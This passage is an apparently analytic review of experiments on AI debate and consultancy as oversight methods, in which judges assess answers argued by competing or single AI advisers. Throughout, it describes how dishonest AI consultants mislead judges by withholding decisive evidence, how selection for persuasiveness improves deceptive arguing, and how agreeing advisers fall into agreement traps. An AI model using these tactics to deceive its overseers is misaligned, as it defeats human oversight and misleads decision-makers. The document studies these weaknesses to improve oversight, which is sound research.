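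The advocates were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even then, and in the paper's printed transcript their second speeches mostly accuse the other side of misreading a quotation. Stronger models may refute better. The task also favours disclosure, because the judge lacks a passage from the story, and an advocate who quotes the right one has supplied most of what the judge needs. The battery director's case is similar if her main difficulty is that she hasn't seen the right records, but less so if she has them and can't tell what they imply.

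Having an opponent made more difference during training. As the debaters trained, they quoted 96% more words from the stories, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the most trained version than with the least trained. The consultants ended up quoting about 70% less, though that drop was barely distinguishable from noise, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Training them did not make the judge more accurate. So expecting an opposing case apparently pushed the models to quote more evidence, even though the rebuttals had little visible effect. This supports the premise that advocates gain from exposing each other's weaknesses, but the director benefits only if somebody has trained her models against an opponent.

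### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Advocates who can quote a hidden text are bound to help a judge who cannot read it, so the story experiments are weak evidence that debate would help a judge who has the material but doesn't understand it. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, again with AI models as judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three of the sets came with an article that only the advocates could read. In the others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same information, so the advocates' only advantage was greater ability.

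When only the advocates could read the article, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering unaided, though every judge did better when it read the article itself. When there was no hidden article, the benefit mostly disappeared. Among judges weaker than the advocates, GPT-3.5 gained from debate on the text-only questions, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse than on its own. Debate also made the judge less accurate when it was the same model as the advocates. Judges were more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easier to beat than the judge answering unaided.

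These results bear on whether a judge can recognise a weak point once someone shows it. An error in a physics argument may be harder to recognise than a quotation from a story. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting the number of turns from three to one. They suggest that other judges might do better, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

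They also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which a second model argues against the adviser's chosen answer. This comparison is the closest to the director's choice. In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the adviser's answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing when the adviser was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

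The value of that trade depends on how often the adviser errs. Suppose 80% of its findings are sound, and an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy on those by five points and raises it on the faulty ones by twenty. The two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 5 and 0.2 × 20 both equal four. If 90% of the findings were sound, the same opponent would lower the judge's average accuracy. In the study, overall accuracy was roughly equal on the questions without a hidden article, and open consultancy was more accurate on those with one. The director might still want the opponent, because a pilot line built on a false finding could cost her more than a missed opportunity.

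A critic brought larger gains in the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, whose AI judges could also see the whole problem. The study used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Debate beat open consultancy in three of the five model pairings, raising the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. For the pairing that gained on programming, the gain fell to about seven points under a simpler prompt.

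Judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained, they endorsed incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. An adviser who explains a solution makes it easier to accept, whether or not it is right. The critic gave judges something specific to test, such as an input that breaks the program or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. To check whether the extra computing alone could explain the gain, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one for the same programming pairing, and debate still did better.

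A single critique produced nearly all of the gain. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw only the critic's opening message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange in 94–99% of cases. Once a judge has run the failing input through the program, the proposer can say little that would change the verdict, and further argument from the critic adds nothing. This fits the 2018 argument quite well, since the weak point decides the matter. It fits less well with the idea that judges need a long exchange to reach that point, at least for errors that a single example can expose.

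According to Elasky and colleagues, a critique is useful only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests what the critic says. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, yet debate had no effect in two of them, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving.

In those two pairings neither condition held, and the judges treated the critic's messages as testimony, summarising them and weighing them by their source. Checking fell in one pairing, as already described, and the smallest judge checked its verdicts in 61–67% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in 25–53% with one. So an opposing argument can reduce checking. Five pairings are too few to show whether the judges stopped checking because the critics were uninformative or because the judges were weak. The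 critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object to a bad solution. A judge who relies on such a critic will therefore tend to make the director's most damaging mistake, accepting a faulty finding because the opposing model raised no serious objection.

The critics in this study could also agree with the proposer, and they often should have. The director's second model must always object, so she learns nothing from the fact that it objects, only from the content of its objections.

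### Advisers who try to agree

If rebuttals add so little, telling the models to oppose each other might be a mistake. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told two models to resolve their disagreement and had an AI judge read the result. The models first answered expert-level questions in science and other fields independently, and the researchers kept 620 cases where the models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In the other condition, each looked for the crux, the specific point that caused the disagreement, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's.

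Weak judges did much better after joint resolution than after debate, averaging 62.1% correct compared with 49.2%. They averaged 57.0% after double consultancy, where both models argued without seeing each other, and 19.6% on their own. One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a coin toss between them would have scored 50%, and the judges did no better than that after five rounds of debate between two stronger models.

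That result is evidence against the premise that judges recognise flaws. The success of joint resolution doesn't support the premise either, because the judges hardly had to recognise anything. The advisers nearly always reached agreement, and one judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier of the consensus, but it verified very little if it accepted almost every consensus. Its accuracy is close to the share of cases in which the advisers settled on the truth. When they settled on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap, the judge accepted that answer too.

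Always accepting the answer of the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly above joint resolution. With the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, joint resolution scored 67.6%, against 64.9% for the better adviser. But with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 56.5% against 64.4%, so discussion gave worse results than ignoring the weaker model. GPT-4o was easily persuaded, switching from a wrong answer to the right one in half of its recorded choices and from the right answer to a wrong one in 36%.

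Joint resolution removes the motive that Irving and colleagues relied on, because neither adviser gains by exposing the other's errors. How well it works depends on the advisers' willingness to concede at the right moments, and Jiang and colleagues assume throughout that both are honest. They found that joint resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges of the GPT-4o and Claude pair, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges apparently benefited from seeing the advisers disagree.

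If the director's models must oppose each other and she can't follow their dispute about the production line, she has to guess between two confident recommendations. If the models work towards agreement instead, the attacking model may give way too soon. She then receives a single recommendation, which may mention the production line only as a point the models have already settled.

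## Do people find a hidden answer more often when two advocates argue?

Between 2022 and 2024, four experiments tested whether opposing arguments help a human judge answer a question about a long story that the advocates have read. In the first two, the judge could also skim the story briefly, and the arguments didn't help. In the other two, the judge saw only what the advocates quoted, and judges answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy whenever the advocates were skilled.

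The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words, many of them science-fiction stories. The two later teams kept only questions that unhurried readers had answered correctly and that most readers given 45 seconds had got wrong. They then paired each right answer with the wrong option that had tempted readers most.

In one example from the 2022 experiments, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. An advocate for the wrong answer can still quote the ship's fear of displeasing its masters and argue that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

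Fiction suits these experiments because a judge is unlikely to know the plot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of cases. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the hope that a judge who has never seen the story can do as well as an expert who has read it.

A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so the later experiments checked quotations automatically. Khan and colleagues used software that searched the story for each quotation, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It highlighted exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow, and judges were told to trust only the green ones.

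### The null results of 2022

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers as advocates. The writers defended right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three short passages from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

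The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen. Each worker answered some questions with only the story, some with the passages both writers had picked as well, and some with the passages and the arguments. Seeing the passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On the questions whose wrong option was tempting by both of the team's measures, about half of the total, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with the passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

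Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading case. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after finding them too misleading. The short time limit was a less likely cause, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

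*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, added rebuttals. Writers responded to each of the existing arguments, and in a check of four stories, most rebuttals addressed the argument they were attacking. The team tried out 32 judges and kept the better half, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

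| What the judge had | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and both sides' passages | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| The same, plus the opening arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| The same, plus the rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

These differences were not statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

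Raters gave every type of argument more than 7 out of 10 on average, with slightly higher marks for the correct side, so weak writing doesn't explain the result. The questions may be part of the explanation. Some had a plainly false option, which put its advocate at a strong disadvantage. Others asked about something like a story's mood, so both sides could make a reasonable case. The team suspected that questions of the second kind made reading comprehension a particularly hard test for debate, and thought that debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

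In both experiments, judges who saw the arguments did no better than judges who had just the story and the passages each side had chosen. Most people can read a thousand words or more in five minutes, a fair part of a 5,000-word story. The null results therefore show that arguments added little for people who could already see the best evidence and read the text around it. The battery director can open her test records too, but a few minutes with six years of them would tell her far less.

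### Debate with a judge who cannot see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as advocates and judges. The judge first stated a probability for each answer. Both advocates then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the advocates took turns until the judge chose to stop. Each advocate could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so that judges saw a similar amount of text per round in both formats.

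The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at 50–50 without asking for another round scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends 90% sure scores about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The rule rewards honest probabilities and severely penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for each round discourages the judge from asking for more rounds until the whole story has been quoted.

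The researchers collected 413 sessions in 2023, some with human advocates and some with GPT-4, then a leading model. People were always the judges.

| Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
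| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human advocates, judges scored ten percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. By that estimate, debate closed more than half of the gap between consultancy and a perfect judge's score.

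The statistical evidence is not strong, though. The *p*-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.0487 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They did not adjust it for having made several comparisons. They also began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, by which time the group of participants had changed. Many participants were unusually skilled, too, and the two judges who got every human debate right both co-wrote the study.

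Consultancy did worse mainly because a human consultant could lie well. Consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. This rate can be below 50% because a consultant who refuses to say anything useful doesn't simply leave the judge guessing. The judge knows which answer the consultant has to defend, so an evasive consultant seems to have a bad case.

Debate was also quicker and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% for human consultancy. If consultants had quoted less, judges would have accepted fewer of their wrong answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser has to back up every claim with evidence because nobody else can challenge it. In a debate, the judge can give some credit to a claim that a well-informed opponent has not disputed.

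The judges' scores are less favorable than their accuracies. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three formats. In those three, the average judge would have scored better by giving both answers even odds and stopping immediately. These judges were right far more often than chance, but they lost points for the extra rounds and lost more for their confident mistakes.

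Some readers thought a ten-point gain was too small to count as a success. Julian Michael replied that consultancy is already a reasonably strong baseline when the judge is skilled and persistent. Judges could question the consultant until they were satisfied, and they learned to do this well. They asked for longer extracts around suspicious quotations, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. They also presented the opposing account and asked the consultant for evidence against it. A dishonest consultant could still win, but only by withstanding this questioning. The earlier criticism of this baseline still applies, however, because a coin toss assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

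Michael added that a story takes only about half an hour to read, so the advocates didn't know much more than the judge. He expected debate to help more as that gap in knowledge widened. This is plausible, because a judge's questions are less likely to uncover the missing passage when there is more material. The experiment did not vary the size of the gap, so it did not test his prediction.

### Why GPT-4 did not reproduce the result in 2023

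Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued. Consultancy scored two points higher, but that difference could easily be chance. Both AI formats scored between the two human formats.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges said it was hard to get new evidence out of it. They rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, while human debaters got 2.5.

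Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie shows the judge which side the consultant is on, while an honest consultant can never fully remove the suspicion that it is hiding something. They thought the model might have lied poorly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, and noted that they had not put much effort into its instructions.

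GPT-4's failure is therefore weak evidence about debate between capable models. An opponent is most useful when the first adviser can mislead the judge, and GPT-4 usually couldn't. If AI advisers become better than GPT-4 at defending false answers, as the human consultants were, consultancy should become less accurate, leaving debate more room to help.

### AI advocates that did help

Khan and colleagues tried again with GPT-4-Turbo in the winter of 2023–24. That model is now several generations old, but they got much better performance from it. Before each argument, it drafted its reasoning in private and listed quotations it might use. They instructed it to attack the opponent's case in the second round and defend its own in the third. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive.

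Thirty people practised judging on easier questions, with the correct answers shown afterwards, and then took a test without feedback. The researchers kept 21 of them, based on how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They avoided selecting on accuracy because nobody has the correct answers in real oversight. The judges who agreed most with the others were also the most accurate. The 21 then did exercises in stating their confidence and spent five weeks on trial versions of the experiment.

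The main test used 47 questions and 953 judgments. Debaters could write up to 150 words each in each of the three rounds and consultants up to 300, so that neither format gave the judge more to read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. In a separate run with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The 88% scored by people who judged debates isn't directly comparable to the 89% scored by people who could read the text. The 89% comes from the people who originally tested the QuALITY questions, and they chose between four answers, while the judges chose between two. Khan and colleagues had also removed the questions that confused careful readers, so they treat 89% as a minimum for what people with the story would score. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so a person who accepted such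 a model's answers would probably have beaten the people who judged debates.

Judges were equally accurate in interactive debates, where they could question the advocates, and in static ones, where they only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let judges steer the advocates towards whatever they are unsure about. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, more clearly in the static one (*p* = 0.001) than in the interactive one (*p* = 0.048). In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the judge's place.

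Judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancy, and tended to be less sure than they should have been. When the researchers discarded static-debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. In the earlier experiment, judges of human debates were overconfident when they reported high confidence, so it isn't clear that debate reliably makes judges cautious. The difference could come from the calibration exercises, or from a rule that capped stated confidence at 95%.

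Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers pooled up to six people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, debate accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different transcript, so pooling may have made up for weak debates as well as careless judging, and the data don't show how much of the gain came from each.

### How the judges went wrong

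Both teams read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A verdict can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate for the right answer used the evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
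| That advocate did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | – | 26% | – |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| The judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| The judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

The figures for human advocates come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and the two teams did their labelling separately, so small differences mean little. In both experiments, though, judges of consultancy usually went wrong because they never saw the passage that would have settled the question, while judges of debates often went wrong because the honest advocate had that passage available and failed to use it.

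These failures need different remedies. Greater capability should help an honest advocate find the decisive passage more often, but it should also help a dishonest consultant hide it. The judge can't tell whether a consultant who presents no contrary evidence is hiding some or has found none.

In about a third of the wrongly decided human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other advocate could respond. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent such mistakes.

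### Why persuasive advocates can raise accuracy

An advocate trained to be persuasive might mislead judges more often. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges, because the experiment needed far more verdicts than people could give. They made 20 advocates of different strengths from four models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The advocates then debated one another in a tournament.

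The researchers rated the advocates with the Elo system used in chess. If two advocates have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Each advocate had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the right answer, the copy with the right answer should win 64% of debates between two copies of that model. With a gap of 200 points, it should win 76%. How often the right answer wins when a model debates its copy therefore depends on this gap, whatever the model's overall strength.

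Models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger models. AI judges were therefore more accurate when stronger models debated copies of themselves. This happened even though the system that picked the drafts had no information about which answers were right and selected arguments only for how likely they were to persuade the judge.

In consultancy, the same kind of selection lowered accuracy. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer in half of cases and a wrong answer in the rest, and persuades the judge 80% of the time with a right answer and 40% of the time with a wrong one. The judge is then right in 80% of the cases where the consultant argues for the right answer and 60% of the others, or 70% overall. If selection raises the consultant's success rates to 90% and 60%, the judge is right only 65% of the time, because the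 consultant has improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones.

Khan and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to be honest, so the models start with more room to improve at deception. That doesn't by itself explain the opposite result in debate. A likely reason for the debate result is that an opponent can expose a misleading reading of a passage by quoting the next paragraph. Selecting persuasive arguments also gives the honest side a better chance of finding that paragraph. Consistent with this, stronger advocates used more and longer genuine quotations.

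The evidence from people is more limited. In one experiment, human judges read debates between weaker advocates made from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. They were less accurate than human judges in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the two weaker models produced very similar results, even though AI judges had rated them far apart. People and AI judges apparently find different things persuasive, so the steady relationship seen with AI judges may not hold exactly for people.

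Choosing the best of 16 drafts also selects only mildly for persuasiveness. Training a model over many thousands of debates could produce ways of misleading judges that didn't appear in any of the drafts. Khan and colleagues caution that they used only models trained to be honest, and don't know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

The gain from debate does not seem to be confined to easy questions. With AI judges on the same kind of task, Arnesen and colleagues found that debate had a nine-point advantage over single consultancy on both easy and hard questions, though accuracy on the hard ones was only 66% even with debate.

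### What the quotations contribute

Without verified quotations, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who cannot see the text would have no way to object. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations matter by letting AI judges see only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations made them less accurate. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find that format more natural and it is closer to how they use AI models.

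They did not repeat this comparison with human judges, but they did survey the judges, and 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people did in their first experiment. Workers were more accurate when they got the selected passages, but adding the arguments did not increase their accuracy further.

So the rise from 60% to 88% may be due to the quotations rather than the arguing, since the people who scored 60% saw no quotations. Neither of the later experiments included a group that saw each side's chosen passages without commentary. Such a group might have scored as high as the people who read the debates, or higher. If so, a list of the test records each model selects as most important could be as useful to the director as the two cases built on them.

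More quotation is not enough to make judges more accurate, though. Human consultants quoted slightly more per round than human debaters did, and their judges were still less accurate. It matters who picks the passages, because a single adviser defending a false answer leaves out the passage that would expose it, while an opponent has a strong incentive to supply it. This fits the economists' argument that opposed parties help mainly by disclosing what the other side would withhold.

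The information gap probably explains much of the difference between the null results and the later successes. Michael and colleagues named three changes that might have made debate work: judges could continue the debate as long as they wanted, they could ask questions, and they could not read the story. The first two are less convincing because judges in the static debates of 2024 read a fixed three rounds, asked no questions and still scored 88%. That leaves the third, which made judges depend on the advocates for all their evidence. This explanation is an inference, because the studies also differed in their judges, advocates and questions, and no experiment with human judges has varied the gap alone. AI judges benefited much less consistently in the tests without a gap described earlier.

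A quotation check also helps less outside fiction. It shows that certain words appear in a text, and in a short story a single passage can settle what happened. In the director's case, the model defending the finding can quote a genuine record of a long-lasting cell and still mislead her if that cell came from the new production line. The attacking model would need to show her how all the cells were divided between the two lines, and no single quotation can show that. Software could recompute how many cells came from each line using the records, but she would still have to decide whether the comparison was fair.

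## Do opposing models correct people who already hold a view?

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the plot until they heard from an advocate. The battery director, by contrast, may have believed in the additive before anyone analysed the records. She has also seen the system succeed, and she may want the finding to be true.

Two recent experiments asked people for an answer, showed them a debate or a single adviser, and then asked again. In both, people were right more often after the debate than before it. Debate did better than a single adviser because it misled fewer of the people who were already right. It did not correct a larger share of those who were mistaken.

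### Judges with opposed views on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (NeurIPS 2025) surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and kept 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They called it true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds and answered again. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. The models could cite a pool of web sources, some reliable and some spreading misinformation, but the judges could not open them. A model arguing for a false claim could therefore cite something that looked like evidence.

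| Judges | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's most prominent figure, an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%), not a gain over their initial beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, so about half of the 15.2 points comes from the drop under consultancy.

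Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the 4.7-point difference in their final scores between the formats could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). A test of whether debate's advantage depended on a judge's views was also inconclusive (*p* = 0.13), so the study doesn't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more than sceptics.

The two groups' first answers were also almost equally accurate. Their opposed views on the pandemic apparently made little difference, perhaps because many of the claims had little to do with those views. A judge could have strong opinions about the pandemic, and even distrust vaccines, without having an opinion on whether men produce more antibodies than women.

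Another problem is that the researchers ran all the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were less than two points more accurate, so the selection didn't favour people who knew much more about COVID-19. But careful people may be better at weighing arguments, which may explain some of the ten-point gap between the formats.

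The conference abstract and full paper of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* differ on whether people judged claims about climate change as well as COVID-19. The abstract describes a human study covering both subjects, with an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points. The full paper says that only AI judges assessed the climate claims, so unless the team ran further human sessions for the conference, its evidence about people comes only from COVID-19 claims. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge who called all of them true would have scored about 80%.

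### People with a mistaken general picture

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. Participants first picked one of two general views of a topic, such as that astronomers have confirmed planets around other stars or that such planets remain speculative. They then answered a narrower question whose wrong answer was consistent with the false view. For planets, the question was whether the James Webb Space Telescope had confirmed its first one around another star in 2023 or had yet to confirm any.

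Each participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the answers. The researchers split the 507 participants across five versions of the experiment and balanced the groups so that roughly half of each group started with the false picture. Each participant saw only one exchange.

Here the general picture did affect the first answers. In the group that read a debate and then answered the same question again, 62% of people with the true picture were right at first, compared with 20% of those with the false one. After the debate, 70% and 44% were right. Most of the improvement was among people with the false picture, though more than half of them were still wrong. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

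Overall, accuracy in this group of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests). In the consultancy group of 80, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change of two people.

By chance, the debate group started ten points lower, below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Including two other groups, who read a debate in the same way before discussing it, gives a better estimate of the gain. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen.

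Final accuracy was modest. Each question had two possible answers, so 53 right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy in the larger sample was clearly better than chance, but about four in ten people were still wrong after reading the debate.

Carro and colleagues contrast the formats using separate before-and-after tests, which were significant for debate but not for consultancy. That doesn't show that the formats differ. The final scores are nine points apart, and a simple test of that difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.25. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives about 0.03, but that comparison favors debate because the debate group happened to start with lower accuracy. With all 324 debate readers included, both comparisons give about 0.1. The result points in the same direction as the COVID-19 study, but by itself it is weak evidence that debate beats a single adviser.

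### Protecting right answers

In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in each format. Nearly all of debate's advantage among these judges therefore came from fewer switches from right to wrong.

The same pattern appears when the judges in each study are divided by their first answer.

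| Study and format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Consultancy misleads people about as much as it corrects them, because the adviser is assigned a side at random and strongly influences the judge. In the COVID-19 study, 75% of judges who started out wrong changed their answer when the adviser argued for the truth, and 51% of judges who started out right changed theirs when the adviser argued against them. In a debate, people hear arguments for both sides, so fewer of them change their answers.

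A single adviser who is right corrects people more often than a debate does, 75% of the time compared with 45%. This matters to the director because her system is right more than half the time. Judges in the COVID-19 study ended up right 84% of the time when their adviser defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. If people responded the same way to an adviser that chose its own side, and it were right 70% of the time, they would be right in about 70% of cases (0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37%), the same as with debate. If the adviser were more reliable than that, people would be right less often with debate, on average.

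Many models would meet that standard on the questions Carro and colleagues used. Five commercial models, answering without any debate or assigned belief, scored between 85% and 93%. People who accepted one of those answers would have been right far more often than the people who read debates. But the experiment is meant to represent cases where nobody knows whether the model can be trusted, and in those cases debate's protection against a wrong adviser may be worth a lower average accuracy.

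In the COVID-19 study, debate also corrected a smaller share of mistaken judges when they were more confident at the start: 62% of those with a confidence of 40 or less, 50% of those in the middle, and 33% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the most confident group, 42%, though that difference could be chance. Carro and colleagues found that people with low initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than the rest, but this difference was not significant either. If the pattern is real, a director who is already convinced of the finding is the hardest to correct.

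### Confidence after hearing one side or two

The COVID-19 study measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Here *p* is the probability a judge gives to an answer, and *o* is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A judge who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it is correct and 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

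| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Both groups of judges began slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. Debate produced a real but small improvement that left judges slightly better than that baseline, while consultancy left them much worse. Judges who were more than 80% sure remained clearly overconfident in both formats.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, both formats made people more confident. Among people who read a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100, and accuracy rose too. After consultancy, in which people questioned one adviser, confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Average confidence ended about 25 points above accuracy after consultancy, compared with about 10 points after a debate.

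A decision-maker might respond by acting only on verdicts she feels sure about. Among people who had read a debate, 75% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right. Lowering the threshold to 75 gave almost the same accuracy, 74%, so the stricter threshold discarded more verdicts without making the rest much more reliable.

### Does the correction reach a related question?

In the transfer test described earlier, 58.4% of 89 people answered a related question correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing.

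In this group, 31% of people who started with the false picture were right about the debated question beforehand, and 48% were right about the related question afterwards. Among people who started with the true picture, the figures were 73% and 71%. This is roughly what one would expect if the debate changed some mistaken people's view of the whole topic and left other people's views unchanged. But the questions before and after were different, so a difference in difficulty could account for part of the change.

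People who started with the false view ended up split almost evenly, on both the debated question and a related one, so the debate corrected some of them but not most. Participants in both studies gave their second answer in the same session as the debate, so the results don't show how long a correction lasts.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. After collecting the data, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and counted each group's majority as its verdict. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

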